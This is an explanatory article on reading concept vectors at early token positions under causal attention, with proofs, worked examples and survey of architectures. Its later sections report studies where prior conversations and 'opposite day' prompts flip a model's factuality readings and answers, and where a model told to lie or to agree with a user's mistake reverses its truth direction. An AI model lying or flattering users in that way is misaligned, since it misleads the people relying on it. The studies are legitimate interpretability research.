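# Reading Concept Vectors at Early Tokens: What Causal Attention Allows a First Mention to Carry

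## Why a token's state cannot contain later text

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as anger, dishonesty or guilt. Researchers use these vectors to measure what a model represents about a text, and some add them back into the model to change its behaviour. A model has separate activations for every word it processes, so researchers must choose which word to read them from when extracting a vector. When the concept concerns a person in a story, the person's name is an obvious candidate, and its first occurrence is often the easiest to find. In most current language models, however, the activations at a word depend only on that word and the words before it, so they cannot contain information about the person that comes later in the story.

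Consider a story of three sentences:

> At eight Edmund opened the shop. A customer asked to see the silver watch, and by noon the watch was gone. The thief was Edmund.

The story does not reveal who took the watch until the last sentence. A second version is identical except that its last sentence is "The thief was the customer." A researcher who reads a "thief" vector at Edmund's name in the opening sentence gets the same number from both versions. A better vector or a deeper layer would not distinguish them either, because the activations at that word are the same in both.

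### Tokens, states and attention

A language model works on tokens, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes as words, parts of words, punctuation marks or smaller fragments. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the story has 29. A token position is a token's place in the text, counted from the start. Edmund's name appears at positions 3 and 28. Each occurrence of a name or phrase that refers to him is a mention, so the story has two. The evidence, meaning the words that settle whether the concept applies, is at positions 25 to 28.

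The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of processing steps called layers. A token position's vector at a given layer is its state, also called the residual stream. Hydari and Iqbal write the states at one layer as a matrix with one row for each token position and *d* columns, where *d* is the number of components in a state. Each layer adds its result to the existing state, so *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models encode the direction of cause and effect, describes the state as a running sum of all contributions up to that layer.

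A layer has two parts. One is a small feed-forward network, which works on the state at each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions, so that a stack of layers amounts to repeated rounds of mixing, as Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, puts it. For attention, the model computes three vectors from each state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Position *i* then collects a weighted average of values:

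$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_u e^{s_{iu}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of a query or key, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and $o_i$ is the output. The mask $M_{ij}$ has entries of 0 or −∞ in the notation of Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*. In causal attention, the mask is 0 when *j* is at or before *i* and −∞ when *j* comes after. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, every later position gets a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the sum in the denominator. Training does not change this, because the mask is a fixed part of the architecture.

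The prefix of position *t* consists of all tokens up to and including *t*, and its upstream context is the text before *t*. For the first mention of Edmund, the prefix is "At eight Edmund" and the upstream context is "At eight". In an application, the prefix usually also includes text that comes before the story. Hydari and Iqbal list system instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool outputs among the tokens a model may already have in its context, so the first mention in a story may not be the first in the input.

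To turn states into a concept vector, researchers most simply subtract averages. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, take two contrasting sets of prompts and compute, for a given layer *l* and token position *i*, the mean state $\mu_+$ over one set and $\mu_-$ over the other. The concept vector is the difference, scaled to length one:

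$$v_i^{(l)} = \frac{\mu_{+,i}^{(l)} - \mu_{-,i}^{(l)}}{\lVert \mu_{+,i}^{(l)} - \mu_{-,i}^{(l)} \rVert}$$

For a "thief" vector, one set would hold stories whose named character turns out to have stolen, and the other would hold stories whose character turns out to be innocent. Projecting a new state onto *v* gives the reading. The common alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* trains one logistic probe per layer, always on the state at the last token of the prompt. With either method, the result depends on which layer and which token position the researcher chooses.

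### One attention step by hand

Suppose a text has three tokens with values 1, 3 and 10, and each position spreads its attention weight equally over itself and the positions before it. Position 1 can draw only on itself, so it outputs 1. Position 2 outputs 2, the average of 1 and 3. Position 3 outputs the average of all three values, 14/3, or about 4.67. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) uses the same arrangement as a building block in a proof. It sets all query-key products to zero, so causal attention returns the running average of the prefix.

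Now change the last value from 10 to 100, which plays the part of a different ending.

| | Output at position 1 | Output at position 2 | Output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, last value 10 | 1 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Causal mask, last value 100 | 1 | 2 | 34.67 |
| No mask, last value 10 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| No mask, last value 100 | 34.67 | 34.67 | 34.67 |

With the mask, the new ending alters the third output and leaves the other two alone. Without the mask, all three outputs move.

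A second layer cannot carry information about later text back to position 1. Applying the same averaging to the masked outputs 1, 2 and 4.67 gives 1, 1.5 and 2.56. With the changed ending, the second layer gives 1, 1.5 and 12.56. The first two numbers are again the same in both cases, and they would still be the same after a hundred layers.

### The proof, and why depth does not help

For a model with fixed weights, the state $h_t^{(l)}$ at token position *t* and layer *l* depends only on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$. The proof is by induction over layers.

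Before the first layer, the state at position *t* depends only on the token $x_t$ and a code for the position number *t*, so the claim holds at layer 0.

Suppose that after layer *l* − 1, the state at every position *j* depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_j$. In layer *l*, the query at position *t* comes from $h_t^{(l-1)}$, and only keys and values from positions *j* ≤ *t* receive any weight. The denominator of the attention weights sums over the same positions, so the attention output at *t* depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_t$. Normalisation, the feed-forward network and the residual additions operate on each position separately, so they bring in no other tokens. The state at *t* after layer *l* therefore depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and by induction the same is true after every layer.

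Attention at position *t* draws only on positions up to *t*, and everything else in the model works position by position, so a token's state cannot contain later text. *ENTP* (2024), a paper about using encoders for next-token prediction, gives these two facts as the main observation behind its own proof about decoders. The limit is harder to show for a looped transformer, which sends its states through the same layers several times. In the one that *InfuseLoop* (2026) describes, each state is numbered by the token it helps to predict, and a state with a higher number can feed a state with a lower one. An induction over cycles and layers shows that every state still depends only on tokens the model had received by the time it computed that state, a property the paper calls "prefix causality".

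This conclusion holds for any number of layers. An early token, which is near the start of the text, is easy to confuse with an early layer, which is a processing step near the start of the stack. At the same token, a later layer's state results from more computation on the same prefix. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), for example, tracks how well a concept separates two sets of texts across layers at a fixed token position. If such a curve for "thief" rose steeply between two layers at Edmund's first mention, the rise would reflect further computation on "At eight Edmund" and could not come from the last sentence.

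### Identical prefixes, and what a state can still predict

If two texts share a prefix, their states at the end of that prefix are identical at every layer. The two versions of the watch story share a prefix through position 27, the word "was" in the last sentence. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) built sentences with the same first half and second halves that either paraphrased each other or diverged in meaning. They describe the token embeddings of the first half (their term for final-layer states) as "identical by construction". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that when a text names an entity and later assigns it an obligation, replacing the obligation leaves the entity's state unchanged.

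This can make it impossible to extract a concept vector at a first mention. Suppose each story in a set has two versions that are identical until the reveal, which shows the named character to be guilty in one and innocent in the other. At the character's first mention, the mean state over the guilty versions equals the mean over the innocent versions, so their difference is the zero vector and the formula above would divide by zero. A probe on those states must give the same answer for both versions of a story, so it is right on exactly half of the versions, however many stories are used.

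The identity assumes the same tokens, the same positions and exact arithmetic, and software can disturb all three. A tokeniser may split "Edmund" differently when the next characters turn it into "Edmundson", so prefixes that look alike on the page can contain different tokens. Hydari and Iqbal also list batch composition and low-level numerical routines among the reasons why one prompt can produce slightly different probabilities from run to run. States compared across a shared-prefix pair should therefore agree up to rounding error. A larger gap points to misaligned tokens or a model that is not strictly causal.

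Identical states for identical prefixes do not mean that an early state is uninformative about what follows. Write *S* for the state at a position, *P* for its prefix and *F* for the text that comes after. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by their mutual information *I*, and the constraint takes this form:

$$I(S; F \mid P) = 0$$

In words, someone who already has the prefix learns nothing further about the later text from the state. The reason is short. For a given prefix the state can take only one value, so it has no variation left with which to track the ending. The condition on *P* is essential. Without it, the general inequality is

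$$I(S; F) \le I(P; F)$$

and the right-hand side is often well above zero, because openings and endings go together in real stories. An early state may therefore hold a guess about Edmund that the prefix supports. The same goes for a published story that the model met in training, whose opening may be enough to call up its ending. But a probe that predicts guilt from first-mention states above chance has found nothing that a good enough classifier could not get from the words of the prefix.

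A state can, by contrast, carry a lot of information about the text up to its own position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions about the weights, different tokens after the same preceding text almost surely produce different states at any chosen layer. Its SIPIT algorithm uses this to recover a whole input from the states, one token at a time. A linear probe may still fail to read out a particular concept from such a state, so a blank reading at the first mention is not a sign that the model discarded the earlier text.

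The constraint also has a large practical benefit, so developers are unlikely to drop it casually. To generate each new token, a causal model needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. These come from states that no later token can change, so the model computes them once, stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them, as Gu and colleagues describe. If an ending could alter the state at Edmund's first mention, the model would have to recompute the stored entries whenever it added a word. The drawback is that the model never updates that early state, so later positions have to carry the correction. They may still use the early state as an address to which they link what the text reveals, a possibility that *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* leaves open.

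### Models in which later text reaches earlier states

The induction showing that a token's state cannot contain later text does not hold for some architectures. Some drop the causal mask for all or part of the input, and others keep the mask but let positions compete with each other elsewhere in the layer.

**Encoders.** An encoder reads a complete text with bidirectional attention, so every position can draw on every other. In the story, the state at the first "Edmund" can then carry the fact that he is the thief. T5 and BART have encoders of this kind, as does T5Gemma 2, a current encoder-decoder model that Gu and colleagues use. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a text-embedding model that runs 24 bidirectional layers and then averages the states of all positions into one vector (pooling). A researcher can still get a reading of the prefix alone by giving the encoder only the prefix.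 *ENTP* does this for each position and keeps the last state, which requires a new run for every token.

**Bidirectional prompts and images.** A model can generate text causally and still let part of its input attend in both directions. PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, does so for the image, the system prompt and the task prefix together, according to *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of image segmentation in multimodal models. If the watch story were part of such a prompt, its first mention could draw on its ending. That study itself tested a narrower mask, which permits attention from position *q* to position *k* under the condition

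$$M(q,k) = (q \in \mathcal{I} \wedge k \in \mathcal{I}) \vee (q \ge k)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image tokens. Image tokens can draw on one another in any order, and all other pairs obey the causal rule. Gemma 3 follows the same pattern. Google's *Gemma explained* states that the model uses bidirectional attention only with image inputs, so for a text-only story Gemma 3 is an ordinary causal model. Even its image tokens cannot draw on a question that follows the image, as Gu and colleagues point out.

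Public documents are less clear about Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes decoder-only language models, most of them with a separate vision encoder whose attention is non-causal. An image token from such an encoder can hold information from the whole picture before it enters the language model, whatever mask the language model then applies. The 12B version has no separate encoder. A third-party implementation by Hauptmann and Kosmyna (2026), *rlx-gemma 0.2.6*, applies bidirectional attention to vision in the unified Gemma 4 model. This is consistent with Gemma 3, but outside code is weak evidence about Google's design. None of this suggests that Gemma 4 departs from causal attention on plain text.

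Diffusion language models start from masked or random tokens and refine all of them over several passes. In the full-sequence form, each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it in every pass. The LLaDA models process their whole input this way. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that full-sequence models cannot reuse a key-value cache. Shnaidman and colleagues found that tokens before the user's instruction also yielded usable refusal vectors in the LLaDA models, whereas tokens in that position usually yield little of use in causal models.

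Wang and colleagues add that nearly all large diffusion models now work in blocks. Each token in the block being refined can attend to every other token in that block and to the finished text before it. An early token's state can therefore carry information from text up to the end of its block, not just up to its own position. The block size is 4 tokens in SDAR and FLARE, 16 in Nemotron-TwoTower and 32 in Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. If such a model were writing the watch story from its first token, a block of 4 would give the first mention access to one further word, "opened". A block of 32 would cover the whole story, including the unmasking of the thief, but during refinement the early token would have access only to the current draft of the ending, which may still change.

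DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, works with larger blocks of 256 tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model encodes the prompt with causal attention and refines each block with bidirectional attention. It then passes the finished block through the causal encoder before storing the keys and values. The states of a story in the prompt therefore cannot contain later text. When the model is writing a story, a token's state can contain later text from the block being refined, but the stored states of the finished story cannot. Because the same words can have both kinds of state, anyone who extracts a vector from this model has to record which pass it came from. The designers accepted that earlier context cannot attend to the newest block because this let them extend the cache without re-encoding the earlier text.

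**Expert-choice routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) contrasts two ways to route. Under token choice, the router picks a token's experts from that token's state alone, so the induction still holds. Under expert choice, each expert processes the tokens with the highest scores in the whole batch. If an expert has one free place, "Edmund" scores 0.6, and the best-scoring later token scores 0.5, the expert processes "Edmund". If the ending is changed so that a later token scores 0.9, the expert processes that token instead, and the state at "Edmund" changes even though attention is causal throughout.

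This leak carries only routing decisions, but a model can learn to use it during training. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) tested a 2-billion-parameter model that selected tokens within chunks of different sizes. Training loss dropped abnormally with chunks of 512 tokens compared with chunks of 2,048 or 8,192. Shuffling the tokens removed the drop, which the paper takes as a sign that the model had been using information from future tokens. If a researcher runs complete stories through such a model in one pass, the first-mention states could contain the same leak.

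Because a generating model has no future tokens to rank, developers who want expert choice need a workaround. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) lists several, including training a predictor of the router's decisions and making tokens compete only with tokens from other texts. Its own method compares each token's score with a fixed cutoff when the model runs, so no later token can displace an earlier one. Many widely used open models avoid this problem because they use a standard router that selects experts separately for each token. These include Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B, which Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*

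## How earlier text changes what a first mention carries

In a causal model, the state at Edmund's first mention depends only on his name and the words before it, but these can still suggest whether he is a thief. The name has associations from training text, which includes many Edmunds, among them the villain in *King Lear*. Earlier text may also identify him as a thief directly, for instance if a document above the story lists him among the town's convicted thieves. Or it may only raise a suspicion, as it would if the watch story began "The new assistant had debts and a key to the cabinet. At eight Edmund opened the shop." Nobody has stolen anything by the time the name appears, but a human reader already suspects Edmund, and a model's state at "Edmund" can likewise represent him as a likely thief.

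### The best guess a prefix allows

The most that any method can recover from an early state is the probability that the concept applies given the prefix, P(concept | prefix).

Imagine a large collection of shop stories in which the first character named is the thief in one story out of five. Before reading anything, the probability that this character is the thief is 0.2. Some of the stories open with the hint about debts and a key. The hint appears in 60 percent of the stories whose first-named character is the thief and in 10 percent of the others, so it is six times as likely in a thief's story. That factor of six is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

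$$\frac{P(\text{thief} \mid \text{hint})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{hint})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.6. For stories without the hint, the same calculation gives odds of 0.25 × 0.4/0.9, or 1 to 9, which is a probability of 0.1.

The ending doesn't affect either number. Even if the last sentence reveals that the customer took the watch, the right probability at Edmund's first mention is still 0.6, because Edmund is innocent in four in ten stories with that opening. No probe can do better at that position than one that outputs 0.6 for all of these stories.

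The 0.2 is specific to this collection of stories. The same opening would have a much higher number in a collection of confessions by shoplifters. A probe trained on one collection learns that collection's frequencies along with whatever the model represents, so it will give inaccurate estimates for openings from another.

### A ceiling on early accuracy

The same reasoning limits how often an early probe can be right. Take all the stories that share one prefix, and let *p* be the fraction in which the concept applies. The probe receives the same state for each of them and must give the same answer. If it answers "guilty", it is right in a fraction *p* of the stories, and if it answers "innocent", in a fraction 1 − *p*. The better choice is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Averaging over prefixes gives the highest accuracy that any probe can expect:

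$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix}}\left[\max(p,\, 1-p)\right]$$

Now suppose a researcher picks stories so that half contain the hint and half do not. The best probe predicts "guilty" for the stories with the hint, where it is right 60 percent of the time, and "innocent" for the rest, where it is right 90 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent. Only 35 percent of the characters are guilty, so always predicting "innocent" would be right 65 percent of the time. The probe beats this baseline by ten percentage points without access to the endings.

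Above-chance accuracy at a first mention is therefore compatible with causal attention, and the size of the gain depends on the mix of stories. In the original collection, one story in five contains the hint, and the highest possible accuracy is 84 percent, compared with 80 percent for always answering "innocent". Shared-prefix pairs with opposite endings are a useful test because *p* is always 0.5, which allows no gain.

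A probe that only matches the baseline may still be reading something from the state. If the probability of guilt were 0.4 for half the prefixes and 0.1 for the other half, the best guess would always be "innocent", and both the ceiling and the baseline would be 75 percent. The state could still differ between likely and unlikely suspects. The probe's predicted probabilities would show this difference, but its accuracy would not, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls.

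Nobody knows *p* for each prefix of a published story, so the ceiling can be computed only for texts constructed with known frequencies. A score on a small test set can exceed the ceiling by luck.

### The same word after different text

Experiments on ambiguous words show how strongly one earlier word can change a state. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the adjective determines whether "lamb" means the food or the animal. They ran the sentences through Pythia, a family of open causal models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured the cosine distance between the two states at "lamb". Human raters had already judged how related the two uses were on a scale from 1 to 5.

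The distances explained 15 percent of the variance in the ratings for the smallest model and 59.8 percent for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which did best. Agreement between human raters was 64 percent on the same measure. If the states at "lamb" held only the word's usual associations, the distances would not have predicted the ratings. The result covers 504 sentence pairs. Rivière and Trott left out the dataset's ambiguous verbs because the cue to their meaning comes after the verb, as in "broke the promise".

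Rivière and Trott also looked for the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that carry information from the disambiguating word to the noun. In the 14-million-parameter model, one head gave the disambiguating word an average attention weight of 0.76. Disabling that head and a neighbour made the distances explain the ratings less well than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. In a 410-million-parameter model, disabling six such heads had very little effect, probably because other heads have a similar function.

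In an encoder, by contrast, later words also affect the vector of a first mention. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, fed sentences to the bidirectional model RoBERTa one word at a time and found that the first word's vector shifted as they added later words.

More earlier text can give a familiar word a role that has little to do with its ordinary meaning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a long sequence of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. At several points they averaged each word's states over its occurrences in the most recent 50 tokens. As the sequence grew, the later-layer averages for words that were neighbours on the grid came to lie close together. The prompt never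 described the grid, so the model had to infer it from the order of the words.

A word's first occurrence in such a sequence cannot fully reflect its place on the grid, because the walk has shown only one link to it by then, from the word just before. The rearrangement appears in the states of later occurrences, which have more of the walk before them.

The old associations can remain when new ones form. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with the days of the week, which pretrained models tend to arrange in a ring in calendar order, and linked the days in a scrambled order. The calendar ring remained in the two directions along which the states varied most, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next word according to the scrambled order. Someone who looked only at the first two directions would have concluded that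 the earlier text had changed nothing. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory of the original effect. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the attention pattern, the states of each word converge to a tight cluster as the context grows, and the clusters take on the layout of the graph.

### Evidence that builds up over a story or dialogue

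Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked how six emotions rise and fall as a model reads a story. They stopped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. In separate runs without the question, they took the model's state at the last token of each sentence and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from it. They trained the probes on 2,500 synthetic stories and tested them on another 500.

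In one example, the happiness rating falls when the hero drops into a hole, the sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them. Probes at layer 9 predicted such ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes therefore match the ratings the model gives when prompted, but this doesn't show whether those ratings suit the story.

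Bigelow and colleagues track $p(C \mid x_{1:t})$, the probability of the concepts given the text up to sentence *t*. As in the shop example, this probability can depend only on the text so far, and that limit applies again after every sentence. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a shorter account of the study published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes each new sentence as evidence that reweights the possible concepts.

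These ratings concern the story as a whole. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not track concepts that apply to one character. A sad reading at the end of a sentence does not show who is sad, and the study has no direct evidence about readings at a name.

An earlier cue can also be much less explicit than a fall into a hole. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested whether a model's states encode its conversation partner's level of expertise when the partner never states it. They generated 28 dialogues of 12 turns in which Llama-3.3-70B played both speakers, each as a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor. The speakers planned a research project and were forbidden to mention their credentials. For each turn, Okamoto and Sarti read the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its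 reply.

A probe on layer 8 identified the partner's level with 0.79 accuracy, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. A classifier using five surface features, including sentence length and the rate of hedging words, reached 0.32. The model's states therefore seem to combine many small cues in the dialogue.

The 0.79 probably overstates the probe's performance somewhat. It is the best result from a search over layers and turns with only 56 cases. The pairings were also uneven, since students, for example, never talked to other students. A classifier given only the speaker's own level, which the system prompt states, could have predicted the partner's level correctly in 24 of the 56 cases, or 43 percent. The probe still does much better, but 43 percent is a fairer baseline than 25 percent, for the same reason that 65 percent was the fair baseline in the shop example.

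By layer 40 of 80, the probe's accuracy had fallen to near chance, although the prefix was the same. The speaker's own level remained readable at every layer. Okamoto and Sarti then used activation patching to see where the information affects later processing. They took the difference between states from two dialogues with partners of different levels and added it to one of those states. At layer 8 this hardly changed a probe's reading at the last layer (an effect of 0.01, where 1 would be complete transfer), while at layer 36 the effect was 0.86. Probes are weak at the last layer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a measure that used no probe showed a similar transition. In this one model and small set of dialogues, intervening had the most effect at a different layer from the one that was easiest to read.

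### Factuality readings that flip during a conversation

In the examples so far, the readings follow the upstream evidence sensibly. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found readings that came to contradict the facts. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. They asked it yes-or-no questions, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the reply, and read the model's state at that answer token. They kept the wording of the question and answer fixed and changed only the conversation before them.

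To find a factuality direction, they trained a probe on basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with equal numbers of factual and non-factual answers. They then computed a margin over a set of questions:

$$m = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin, or −3 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means the probe scores false answers as more factual than true ones on average.

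A short prompt that declared "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers turned the margin negative. This suggested that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary use is also the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the new direction had to separate true from false answers in both settings.

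Even this sturdier direction flipped in longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it makes increasingly grand claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, and the researchers simply placed the transcripts in its context. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative in both cases, while on unrelated factual questions it stayed positive. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

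| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain the flips as role-play, with states that fit whatever part the model is playing, rather than as a change in the model's beliefs. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which two copies of a model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. The factuality readings swung back and forth as the speaking part changed, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change of belief. In the chakras conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the readings part of the way back.

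Stories had a much weaker effect. The readings hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. Stories may still change a character's states. The questions were about the real world, and a model that separates fiction from fact should not revise its answers about the sun. But a "thief" vector read at Edmund's name concerns what is true inside the story, where the earlier text is the only evidence.

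The experiment covers few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues also took these readings after the answer had appeared, so the readings cannot show that the states caused the model's replies.

### When the concept's direction changes

A flipped reading can have two causes. The model may now process the claim differently while the direction keeps its meaning, or the direction itself may no longer stand for the same concept. To separate them, write the state in upstream context *c* as a background $b_c$ plus, if the concept applies, a contribution $w_c$. Set *y* to 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The reading along a fixed vector *v* is then

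$$v \cdot h = v \cdot b_c + y\,(v \cdot w_c)$$

Changing the earlier text can alter either term. Suppose a researcher extracts *v* in a context where innocent characters have a reading of 0 and guilty ones have a reading of 1, and sets the dividing line at 0.5. The table shows the results of using the same vector and dividing line in other contexts.

| Context | Innocent | Guilty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
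| The one used for extraction | 0 | 1 | Both correct |
| Background adds 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | Innocent character flagged |
| Concept direction at a right angle to *v* | 0 | 0 | Guilty character missed |
| Concept direction reversed | 0 | −1 | Guilty character reads lower than innocent |

In the last three rows, the old vector gives a wrong result even though the evidence may appear earlier in the text and the state may represent it clearly.

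Background changes are common and can occur even when the earlier text contains no meaningful hint. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B-IT a padding prompt that was as long as the prompts under study but not optimised for the task of labelling online comments. The padding alone shifted the states and made existing probes less accurate. In the early layers, most of the shift was common to all the comments, as in the second row of the table, while in later layers more of it varied between comments. So if a "thief" reading rises after someone inserts a sentence about debts and a key, part of the rise may come from the extra tokens. Comparing the result with neutral text of the same length is the natural way to control for this.

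The direction of a concept can also reverse. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones at each layer. The two resulting directions were nearly parallel in fairly early layers, moved apart in the middle layers, and were almost opposite near the end. A factuality vector from the later layers of the honest runs would therefore rank the statements in the lying runs backwards, even though the model had separated true from false under both instructions.

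Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across many wordings of the instruction to lie, and when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They also found it in a spatial task where the model had to say what was left or right from another person's viewpoint. When they copied activity from a few attention heads in the lying runs into the honest runs, both the answers and the directions shifted. They take this as a sign that the two shifts have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation itself produces the lie.

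This helps explain the flips that Lampinen and colleagues observed. On opposite day, the scores for general questions reversed, much as they would if the whole factuality direction had reversed. In the chakras conversation, only the scores for questions about chakras reversed. Reversing the whole direction would have reversed the general questions too, so it is more likely that the model changed how it treats the claims about chakras.

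Vectors that researchers add to a model to change its behaviour have the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed the model towards "Yes" on the chakras questions when no conversation came before them, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed towards "Yes". *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that the direction that most promotes a concept's words in one context keeps only 10 to 40 percent of its alignment with the concept in another, and less than 10 percent in early layers. Those figures concern effects on output, so they don't directly show how much a vector used only for reading would lose. A researcher can measure that loss by placing the same kind of earlier text before characters known to be guilty and innocent, and checking whether the old vector still tells them apart.

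## Choosing the token positions to read

The state at a token contains no information from later text, so a researcher has to find where the evidence appears in each text before choosing a position to read.

### Marking the evidence

In each text, the researcher marks the words that settle whether the concept applies and records the position *e* of their last token. In the watch story, these words are "The thief was Edmund", which end at position 28. At position 27, the sentence could still end with any name. The reading position *r* must therefore satisfy *r* ≥ *e*.

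The position read needs to be late enough in every text. Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of texts with shared prefixes and opposite endings, and reads 30 of the pairs before the two versions diverge. The activations are identical within each of those 30 pairs, so even a perfect probe gets only one of the two versions right. It gets both right in the other 70 pairs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85 percent.

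The innocent version needs its own read position because "The thief was the customer" is complete only at position 29. Reading both versions at position 28 would compare "Edmund" with "the". Reading each version at the word that completes it would compare "Edmund" with "customer", so the vector would contain the difference between those two words along with any trace of guilt. The full stop that follows is a better position because it is the same token in both versions and comes after all the evidence. Its state may still carry something of the word before it, so it also helps to vary the names across stories until each name is guilty as often as innocent.

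Some concepts, such as fear or resentment, may build up over a page, with no single word that completes them. A researcher can cut the text after each sentence, ask readers whether the concept applies so far, and mark the point after which their answer stops changing. Bigelow and colleagues collected similar ratings from a model when they tracked emotions through a story. The researcher needs to wait for a stable answer because later text can overturn earlier evidence. If the watch story continued "or so the customer said, until the watch fell out of her bag", the mark would belong at "bag".

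A researcher who needs to read the first mention has to put the relevant evidence before it, for example by giving the model the text twice and reading the first mention in the second copy.

### Inside a name

Causal attention also limits what the state partway through a name can encode. If a story has an Edmund Hale and an Edmund Shaw, the state at "Edmund" can indicate which one is about to be named only as far as the earlier text does. Tokenisers also split many one-word names. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives the example of "Mandelbrot", which becomes "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". In the dataset used in that paper, 87 percent of the names took two or more tokens.

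The last token is the first one whose prefix contains the whole name, but its state may not hold the name in a form the model can use. Morand and colleagues took the state at a name's last token, fed it back into the same model as if it were an input token, and trained one extra input vector to prompt the model to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of these models, rose from 64 to 93 percent when it also had the original text to copy from. The last token's state is therefore often enough for the model to find the name in the text, even when it isn't enough for the model to spell the name out unaided.

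Names frequent in training data were recovered more reliably, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. Random three-token sequences were recovered only 9 percent of the time, which suggests that the models treat names as units. The 65 percent is a lower bound, because the test counted "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC". Still, an invented character with a rare surname is probably the hardest case, and short, common names avoid most of the problem.

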